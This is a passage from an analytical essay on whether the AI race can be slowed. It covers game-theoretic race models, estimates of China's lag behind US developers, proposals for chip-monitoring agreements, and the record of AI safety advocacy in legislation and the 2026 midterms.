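A company considering slowing down has to worry about its rivals as well as its investors. Governments face similar pressure because they fear losing wars. This is usually called *race dynamics*, in which each developer or state moves faster because it expects its rivals to. If race dynamics are strong enough, the fatalist's first premise could be true even if everyone involved would rather slow down, because nobody can risk going first. Researchers have built mathematical models of such races since at least 2013. In these models, whether the racers can slow down depends a good deal on how bad they think a disaster would be.

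### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described the model that much later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 causes a disaster 30% of the time.

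Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Cutting safety a little makes a team more likely to win but its victory more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its choice alone. If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*) or 1, whichever is smaller. If they know everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% chance of disaster, because if it were any more cautious, the second team would gain by cutting safety to overtake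 it.

The table applies their formulas with μ = 2, so differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody's capability is known | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

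Adding teams usually increases the danger, and so does greater enmity between them. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With μ = 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take chances then, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one. Adding many projects with almost no chance of winning shouldn't matter much either way. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) counted 72 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, but few of them could have paid for a frontier model.

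Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk in most of these cases because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. This can reverse when enmity is low. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, publishing every team's capability lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

Enmity in this model also depends on how bad a team thinks a disaster would be. Only the relative sizes of the payoffs affect what a team does, so we can rescale them to make losing worth 0, winning worth 1 and a disaster worth −*D*. Enmity then equals 1/(1 + *D*). An enmity of 1 means that a disaster is no worse than losing. A team that thinks a disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good has an enmity of only 0.09, even if it can't stand its rivals. If two such teams are fully informed about each other and μ = 2, the risk of disaster is 4.5%, compared with 42% in the top row of the table. Armstrong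 and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust or merging projects, but fear of the technology would also reduce it.

### Luck, speed and regulation

In that model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. The leading state wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where *m* is how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 99% when it is 50. States rarely sacrifice much safety for a lead that adds little to their chance of winning, so risk generally rises with *m*.

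Luck also changes the result about information. States that can see each other's progress may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and abandon caution. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that openness is safer than secrecy unless the race is very decisive. In their main example, secrecy becomes safer when *m*, which measures decisiveness, rises above about 6.

They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the US could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was costing 0.4% of GDP. Frontier AI development is probably more like the bomb effort in 1942 than in 1940, since developers have a fair idea of what they will gain from more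 computing power, and that would make it one of the more dangerous kinds of race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's experiments can cause a disaster. Each side then takes less care, because its own precautions protect it less. This version fits AI better than the original, since several companies test powerful models long before anyone has won.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models when regulation would help. Developers in the model copy whichever behaviour is most successful. Those who ignore safety work *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. In a short race for a very large prize, developers as a group do better by being safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but safe behaviour spreads without regulation only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If ignoring safety makes development 1.5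 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Regulation helps when *p* is between the two thresholds. Above 78% it is unnecessary, and below 33% it makes developers worse off by slowing them down.

Their measure of welfare is the average payoff to the developers. That's sensible for ordinary commercial failures, and the thresholds still hold when a setback hits every developer. But the measure leaves out people outside the industry, who might object to the name "innovation zone", which they give the region below 33%, if the setback could kill them.

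### A game for two

None of these teams can decide not to build AI, but in a simpler game two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and each country expects 0.5 if both make the same choice. The chance of disaster is 10% if one races, 15% if both do, and zero if neither does. A disaster destroys the gains and subtracts a further 1, 6 or 10 from each country's payoff, the three values used in the table. All the numbers are invented. If a disaster subtracts 1, for instance, racing alone is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8.

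| What happens | Disaster costs 1 | Disaster costs 6 | Disaster costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| You race, the rival holds | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| You hold, the rival races | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.475 | −1.075 |

When the loss from a disaster is 1, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 0.275 each, although they would get 0.5 each if both held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the situation fatalists have in mind. Promises to hold don't help, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

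At a cost of 6, a country whose rival holds prefers to hold too, because it gets 0.5 from holding and only 0.3 from racing. If the rival races, the country still prefers to race. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a hare if he expects the others to leave. It is stable for both countries to hold or for both to race, and which happens depends on whether they trust each other. With these numbers, a country should hold if it thinks there is more than a 38% chance that its rival will.

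If the loss from extinction is set at 10 times the value of winning, holding is best whatever the rival does. The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the loss passes 4 times the value of winning, and stops being a stag hunt at 8.5 times. Four times the value of winning is not a high estimate of the loss from human extinction, so a government that believed in a 10% chance of extinction would have trouble arguing that it was in a prisoner's dilemma.

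*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and one country starts ahead. If a catastrophe would be harmful enough, racing is no longer the only stable outcome. In the model, racing is most tempting when the two countries are level, and doubt about whether superintelligence is possible can make a pause more attractive. The paper also describes "subversion", in which the leader pauses out of fear and a less frightened rival races to overtake it. Some of the authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper had not been peer reviewed.

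Their argument that governments are becoming more frightened is weaker than their model. It relies partly on open letters and opinion polls, and the people who sign letters and answer polls don't choose national strategy. Leaders decide whether to race based on how much harm they expect from a disaster and how much they think their rival expects. Suppose both governments privately put the harm at 6, but each believes the other puts it at 1. Each expects its rival to race regardless, so both race, and each takes the other's racing as proof that its belief was correct.

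### Racing by mistake

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, makes the general point without algebra in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026). She writes that people building AI as fast as they can are certainly racing, but that doesn't show that going fast is best for them, even selfishly. She compares them to chess champions playing chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for draughts, and to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

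Grace's distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and not trying to negotiate. Both justifications hold only if the incentives are those of a race. She doesn't claim to have shown how dangerous AI is, so a developer who thinks disaster very unlikely can accept her distinction and keep building. The distinction also doesn't help a worried developer whose competitors are not worried, since the AI they build may harm everyone.

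The strongest case for racing is about what a rival would do if it won. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". In the same year Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". On this view, an authoritarian state that got there first could dominate the others and perhaps set up the kind of permanent regime that MacAskill describes, which would be far worse for the losers than gaining nothing from AI.

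The two-player game can include the fear of losing if we make losing worth −1 instead of 0. Suppose also that two racing countries are equally likely to win. If the harm from a disaster is 6, a country should now hold only if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will, up from 38%. If the harm is 10, holding is no longer the best choice regardless of what the rival does, and the game becomes a stag hunt again. But the fear of losing doesn't change what a country should do when its rival holds, because a country can't lose to a rival that isn't racing. Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore a good reason not to stop alone, but it gives little reason to refuse an agreement that both sides can check. In September 2026, Amodei himself publicly supported *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it.

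*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the source of those quotations, argues against racing from the same assumptions used to justify it. It grants that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed. Such an advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match gradual progress or interfere with it. But developers are also most likely to lose control during a sudden leap, and the system would, by assumption, be able to defeat a superpower's army.

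The same assumption gives rivals a reason to attack first. A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might bomb or hack data centres before the project is finished, gambling that the war would stay limited. If the project succeeds, whoever controls the AI would have as much power over their own citizens as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive that. They conclude that this is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt, and that inspections could solve it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and adds that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race.

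This argument works well against people who want a crash programme because they think superintelligence would be decisive. It has less force against people who only want their country to stay ahead in a useful technology, which Katzke and Futerman say was still the dominant view in American politics when they wrote. Their optimism about inspections also depends on a superintelligence project being separate from the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. By late 2026 that looked doubtful, because the companies closest to the frontier were selling their models widely and could use the same chips to train models and to serve customers.

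### Talking a race into existence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that talk of a race is self-fulfilling. When officials say their country must beat China, they give Chinese officials a reason to speed up, which then confirms that there is a race. In the stag hunt, such talk makes each side less confident that the other will cooperate.

In a well-known precedent, Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he meant to persuade the Americans to give up, but the US Air Force already believed it was far behind, and the US began a rapid build-up. When the US learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the US had more than a thousand. Fear of a rival that wasn't ahead had also driven the atomic bomb project. Albert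 Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

An episode of Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) opens with a clip of President Trump saying, "We are leading China by a lot." A rival that believes it is far behind might relax, or it might decide it has to gamble. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, the side that is behind avoids dangerous technology until it catches up, provided that the two sides are only moderately hostile or that the one behind isn't very capable. In the same model, a wide gap between bitter enemies makes the race more dangerous.

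Experiments suggest that people can race without first working out that racing is in their interest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid kind that built up a risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%. Their unsafe choices depended on their appetite for risk, how they had started, what their opponent did and a fear of falling behind. The experiment is an imperfect guide to AI because the risk fell only on the person who took it, and because the volunteers, unlike AI developers, had no analysts to advise them. But it suggests that reducing the fear of falling behind may matter as much as publicising the danger.

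### Seeing a rival stop

The heads of the leading AI companies describe their situation as a stag hunt. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from that exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what would have to change.

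In their model, two companies advance a technology until they choose to stop for good. Each step raises profits but might end the industry, and this risk depends only on the more advanced company's position. If each can see at once when the other stops, they stop by the point where the percentage gain in profit from another step no longer exceeds the risk of ending the industry. A company that stops there knows its rival will see this and have no reason to go on. If companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may keep racing without ever choosing to stop, which in this model makes disaster certain.

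Trust matters as well as the speed of detection. Suppose each company suspects that the other might be the sort that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and never stopping are both possible. Faster detection can make things worse for a while, because it gives each company a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

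Two months later, the same economists published *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a version in which companies can slow down and speed up again. They assume that safety research advances at a steady rate and that danger arises only when the leading model is ahead of that research. Racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study when the hazard is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At levels in between, both are possible.

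Suppose, as a simplified case, that racing at full speed would raise both companies' profits by 10% a year, and that safety research moves half as fast. Slowing to match safety research would then reduce their profit growth by 5 percentage points a year, so both are better off slowing down if racing carries a constant disaster hazard of more than 5% a year. The companies in this model care only about profits. Executives who also cared about their own lives, or their customers', would slow down at lower hazards.

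Removing competition wouldn't by itself make a company cautious enough. In *Racing to Ruin*, even a monopolist keeps going until the profit from the next step no longer justifies the risk to its own business. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, indifference to harm that falls on others, and the contest with rivals. Removing the rivals eliminates only the last of these.

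Information about rivals is dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice* but mostly helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, because the two results concern different facts. A team that must choose its precautions once has a reason to cut them if it learns that a rival is close behind. If a company can still respond to its rivals, learning that one has stopped gives it a reason to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until release, and AI companies do keep models to themselves for months.

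### How far behind is China?

Many Americans who oppose slowing down assume that China would continue at the same speed and take the lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, examined that assumption in late 2026. It estimated that Chinese developers were about six to seven months behind the American frontier, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could no longer follow American work.

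The shorter figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research group, which found an average gap of seven months between the release dates of comparable models. The author thinks the true gap is about two months longer because American companies hold back their best models and Chinese companies tend to rush their releases. The headline figures don't include this adjustment.

The longer figure draws on estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute estimated that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. It also estimated that China recovers about six and a half of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The two methods give similar results, but there is little evidence on distillation.

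ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", a term from cycling, for the advantages of following closely. Chinese companies can read about techniques that have already worked, buy training data months later at a fraction of the price, and sometimes steal secrets. ChinaTalk doubts that they make up for having fewer chips with better software. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* is also sceptical, and finds no strong evidence of such an advantage in the DeepSeek or Kimi K2 models.

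The size of the American lead over China changes over time. The hosts of ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* recall that the lead had been growing for months when the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared and frightened many people in the US. In June 2026, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai predicted that China would have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year. That would be about eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos, roughly in line with the other estimates.

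### What would happen if America slowed?

ChinaTalk considers two ways for the US to slow down. In one, the government limits the resources companies can use, for example by capping their computing power or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to eliminate much of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If having 16 times as much computing power gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months, so American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of their lead.

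That calculation applies to a single cut. If American computing power stopped growing while China's doubled every year, China would catch up in four years. A limit on automated research is also riskier than it looks if China doesn't adopt one. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models that then do the same, could let a follower cover 13 months of today's progress in much less time.

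In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them, so Chinese companies wait longer for something to copy. If copying gains China about six months, a six-month delay in American releases could leave the balance roughly unchanged. This would give safety testers more time, but it isn't pacing, because capabilities inside the companies would grow as fast as before.

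American companies have begun to make copying harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and a customer who uses a model for programming can still see the code it writes. If the protections work, delaying American releases will slow China less, but China will also start further behind. Whether or not they work, the US has some room to regulate on its own, as long as this delays releases by months and not years.

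ChinaTalk estimates that slowing down would cost American companies some money, but that the lost sales wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese rivals. These estimates weaken the claim that any American restraint would give China the lead, but they don't show what the Chinese government would do.

Astral Codex Ten describes Beijing's strategy as "fast follow", in which China works to catch up in chips and expects to do best at putting AI to use in the economy. So far, that doesn't look much like a sprint to superintelligence. But a powerful Chinese model would force China's leaders to decide whether to require licences, lock the model away, or let the company release it. Mythos alarmed the White House enough that it set up what ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes as an approval regime for frontier models in all but name. If China's leaders were as alarmed, an agreement with the United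 States would become easier.

### Plan A

Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project built its Plan A around such an agreement. In the scenario, the US government sees a run of alarming models, concludes that it has lost control of the situation, and proposes joint regulation to China. The team assumes that American leaders are unusually wise but that Chinese leaders behave as they normally would. As *Introducing Plan A* explains, the team thinks China would accept because it shares the US's worries and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

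*The IAEA Solution* models a related bargain, in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcer because each side gains more from keeping it than from breaking it. Plan A offers China a similar deal, in which both countries raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same rate and everyone in the world can use the resulting models.

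Neither government would trust the other, so the plan relies on counting chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in the US, China or places that depend on one of them. The governments would license every buyer and trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use. They would then move the chips to data centres that the other side's inspectors could monitor. The team estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the remaining 1.5% for a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

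On today's figures, the hidden 1.5% would worry China more than the US. If American companies have 16 times as much computing power as Chinese companies, 1.5% of the American total equals about a quarter of the Chinese total, while 1.5% of the Chinese total is about a thousandth of the American one. Chinese negotiators would presumably notice this and might ask for stricter inspections in America than at home.

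Inspecting data centres partly solves the problem that Fudenberg and Koh found with hidden capabilities, because inspectors can see what a country is training before it releases anything. But better algorithms reduce the hardware needed to train a dangerous model. Once a university department's hardware is enough, someone could cheat with a few missing chips, and no inspection regime could find them all. The plan therefore aims to finish its work in little more than a decade. It would pause development in the mid-2030s at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and have these systems work on alignment under heavy guard for roughly ten years.

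If one side cheated on an agreement or left it, the other would need a way to respond. Fudenberg and Koh cite the AI Futures Project, among others, for outlining how the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres might make both sides keep to an agreement. This threat could deter cheating, but it would also bring back the danger of war that Katzke and Futerman wanted an agreement to remove, especially if inspectors were unsure whether a violation had occurred.

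The chip-monitoring technology isn't ready either. *Introducing Plan A*, whose author has recommended grants to groups working on the technology, estimates that it will take another one to two years. If two governments were frightened into an agreement next month, they would have to either trust each other or keep racing until it was ready.

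## How much have safety advocates changed?

Governments could slow a race that no company can stop alone, but someone has to persuade them to try, and that job falls mostly to safety advocates. Fatalists think the advocates have already failed. They argue that advocates are too few, too poorly funded and too dependent on the companies they criticise to change much, and that their warnings mainly made people want to build AI sooner.

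Safety advocates are few. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 500 people worldwide worked on AI safety outside technical research in 2025, when OpenAI alone employed several thousand. Advocates also get less time with officials than industry does. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, found that 84 of 97 meetings senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023 were with industry.

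It is less clear that safety advocates are outspent. In American elections, the industry's main vehicle is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, had set up a rival network, Public First, to back candidates who want to regulate AI. Public First spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterm elections, by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit. That comparison leaves out a lot of technology money. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million over the cycle,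 mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

Public First could keep up partly because an AI company supports it. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a non-profit tied to the network, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge (2026) adds in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the donation on elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

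One worry is that Anthropic will support only regulation it finds acceptable. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the company has backed only one federal bill. Common Dreams reports that the bill, an industry draft from October 2026, would have overridden some state AI laws and kept the government from blocking a dangerous model unless it posed imminent catastrophic harm. If Bullock is right, the advocates' richest ally has been lobbying for much weaker regulation than most of them want.

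### Did the warnings start the race?

The historical evidence that AI safety advocacy backfired is hard to dismiss. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, traces the leading AI companies to people who feared AI. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event run by the institute that is now MIRI. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference and helped to found OpenAI months later. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the safety field, directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI citing worries about alignment. Landau-Taylor says he asked the head of MIRI and another leader in 2013 whether publicity might inspire people to speed up the research they feared. He says both thought it quite possible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh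 that risk.

Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) had made the same accusation, and some people in the field partly accept it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article on how the movement could broaden its support, says that Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* partly motivated OpenAI's founding. It also quotes AI safety researcher Daniel Filan as saying that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect something had gone wrong.

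But advocates' presence at the start doesn't show how much later AI would have arrived without them. Researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and Google had the money and staff to scale it up. Google was in no hurry to release a chatbot until ChatGPT appeared, so advocates may well have brought the present race forward, perhaps by a few years, but it would very likely have happened without them.

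The backfire charge is also in tension with the claim that advocates are powerless. People who helped to create three of the world's leading AI companies had a great deal of influence, even if its effects were bad. Both claims can be true if the influence came early. In Pierson's urn, a few balls strongly affect the outcome when there are only two others, and advocates in 2010 had similarly few other influences to compete with. By 2026, they face an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

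Landau-Taylor expects safety advocates to repeat the mistake with governments. If they convince Washington that AI is the key to humanity's future, he argues, it will develop AI for the military, as it has done with other powerful technologies. So far the evidence mostly points the other way, towards regulation rather than a crash programme. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that in May 2026, after Anthropic previewed its Mythos model, the administration considered making companies get clearance before releasing some frontier models, and an official compared the idea to drug approval. However, officials were alarmed by a model's hacking ability, and nobody knows what they would do if advocates convinced them that superintelligence was close.

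Landau-Taylor also doubts that delay would help. He thinks American institutions have been getting worse at hard problems, so a later superintelligence would meet a less competent government. He also doesn't expect superintelligence soon. Most people who want to buy time reply that they want it for technical research on alignment, which accumulates no matter who is in the White House. A commenter on *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a forum thread about the essay, argues that if AI is dangerous, it will probably cause smaller disasters before a fatal one, and slower development gives people longer to learn from them. Both replies depend on somebody using the time well, and Landau-Taylor is right that advocates have often been vague about who.

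### From a letter to a law

Safety advocates made their best-known request in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI companies to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. More than 30,000 people signed. No major company announced a pause, no government imposed one, and Elon Musk, who had signed, launched a new AI company within months. In April, Sam Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he presented this as the company's existing plan. The letter got extinction risk into newspapers that had rarely discussed it, though some of that coverage would have come anyway because ChatGPT had already made AI a big story.

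Advocates then tried legislation. California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener wrote with support from safety groups, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how people would use them.

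A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same author. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state (usually within 15 days) and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Most of these companies had already published safety policies voluntarily, so the law mainly stops them from quietly dropping those policies or misdescribing what they do. California probably wouldn't have passed even this without the fight over SB 1047, because Newsom asked a group of experts for advice when he vetoed that bill, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report.

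New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way within a single year. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed to replace much of it with language modelled on California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has since taken up a bill on the same subject, SB 315.

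The European Union has gone further. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added some after ChatGPT appeared, and advocates helped keep them in when France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken them in late 2023. Developers of the most powerful models must now test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market, and levy fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The delays don't affect the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most for catastrophic risk.

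No official in any of these places can forbid a company to start training a model. The European Commission comes closest, because a developer that expected to lose the European market might change its plans. That threat is weaker against a company that trains a model mainly for internal use, such as helping to build the next one.

### Keeping the states free to act

Some of the advocates' clearest successes have been defensive. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a large budget bill to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. This is called *preemption*, because federal law takes the place of state law. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). If it had passed, SB 53 and the RAISE Act might never have existed. AI safety groups opposed it, but so did governors and attorneys general from both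 parties, child-safety campaigners, and musicians worried about imitations of their voices. These other opponents might have won without the help of anyone worried about superintelligence.

President Trump then tried to restrict state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding federal money from the states that passed them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes objections from Republicans as well as Democrats. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said an executive order couldn't block states. The Justice Department set up a task force to sue states, but National Law Review found that several other agencies had stalled on their parts of the order.

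In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft bill that would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, while leaving states free to regulate how people use it. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and the most powerful models would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or harmful action by an AI without meaningful human oversight.

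House Democrats rejected the draft AI bill within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cited a safety group that thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By November, Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill she had written with Obernolte, so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

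Supporters of preemption have had to offer more to get it. In 2025 they offered almost nothing in exchange for a ten-year ban. A year later they were offering audits for a three-year freeze, and Trahan now wants a national minimum that states can exceed. Advocates can take some credit, but states also helped by continuing to pass laws, which gave companies more reason to want a deal.

### The midterms

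The first large test of AI-related campaign spending came in June 2026, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

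The losing side spent nearly twice as much as the winning side, although people often describe this as a victory for industry money. The industry removed one critic from the race, but the winner also says AI needs safeguards. The industry's spending may still have served as a warning to other politicians. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, believes Leading the Future wanted to scare lawmakers out of taking political risks on AI safety. The spending also drew protests from OpenAI employees, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million.

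In November Democrats won both houses of Congress. Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and ten won, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future had won 41 of its 48 races when NDTV Profit published its count, with two still uncalled. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Leading the Future also claimed success.

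In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. The question covered both subjects, so the result doesn't show how many people were thinking about AI models and how many about a data centre being built near their home. An older Gallup poll, from September 2025, is more relevant to slowing AI development. Gold reports that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

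None of this shows that AI decided the election. A president's party usually loses seats in the midterms, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* explains. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to a *Fortune* tally that Stan cites, which suggests that party mattered more in those races than which network paid for the advertisements. Many viewers wouldn't have known the advertisements were connected to AI, since researchers who catalogued more than 175 of them found that most didn't discuss it (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026).

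### What a win rate measures

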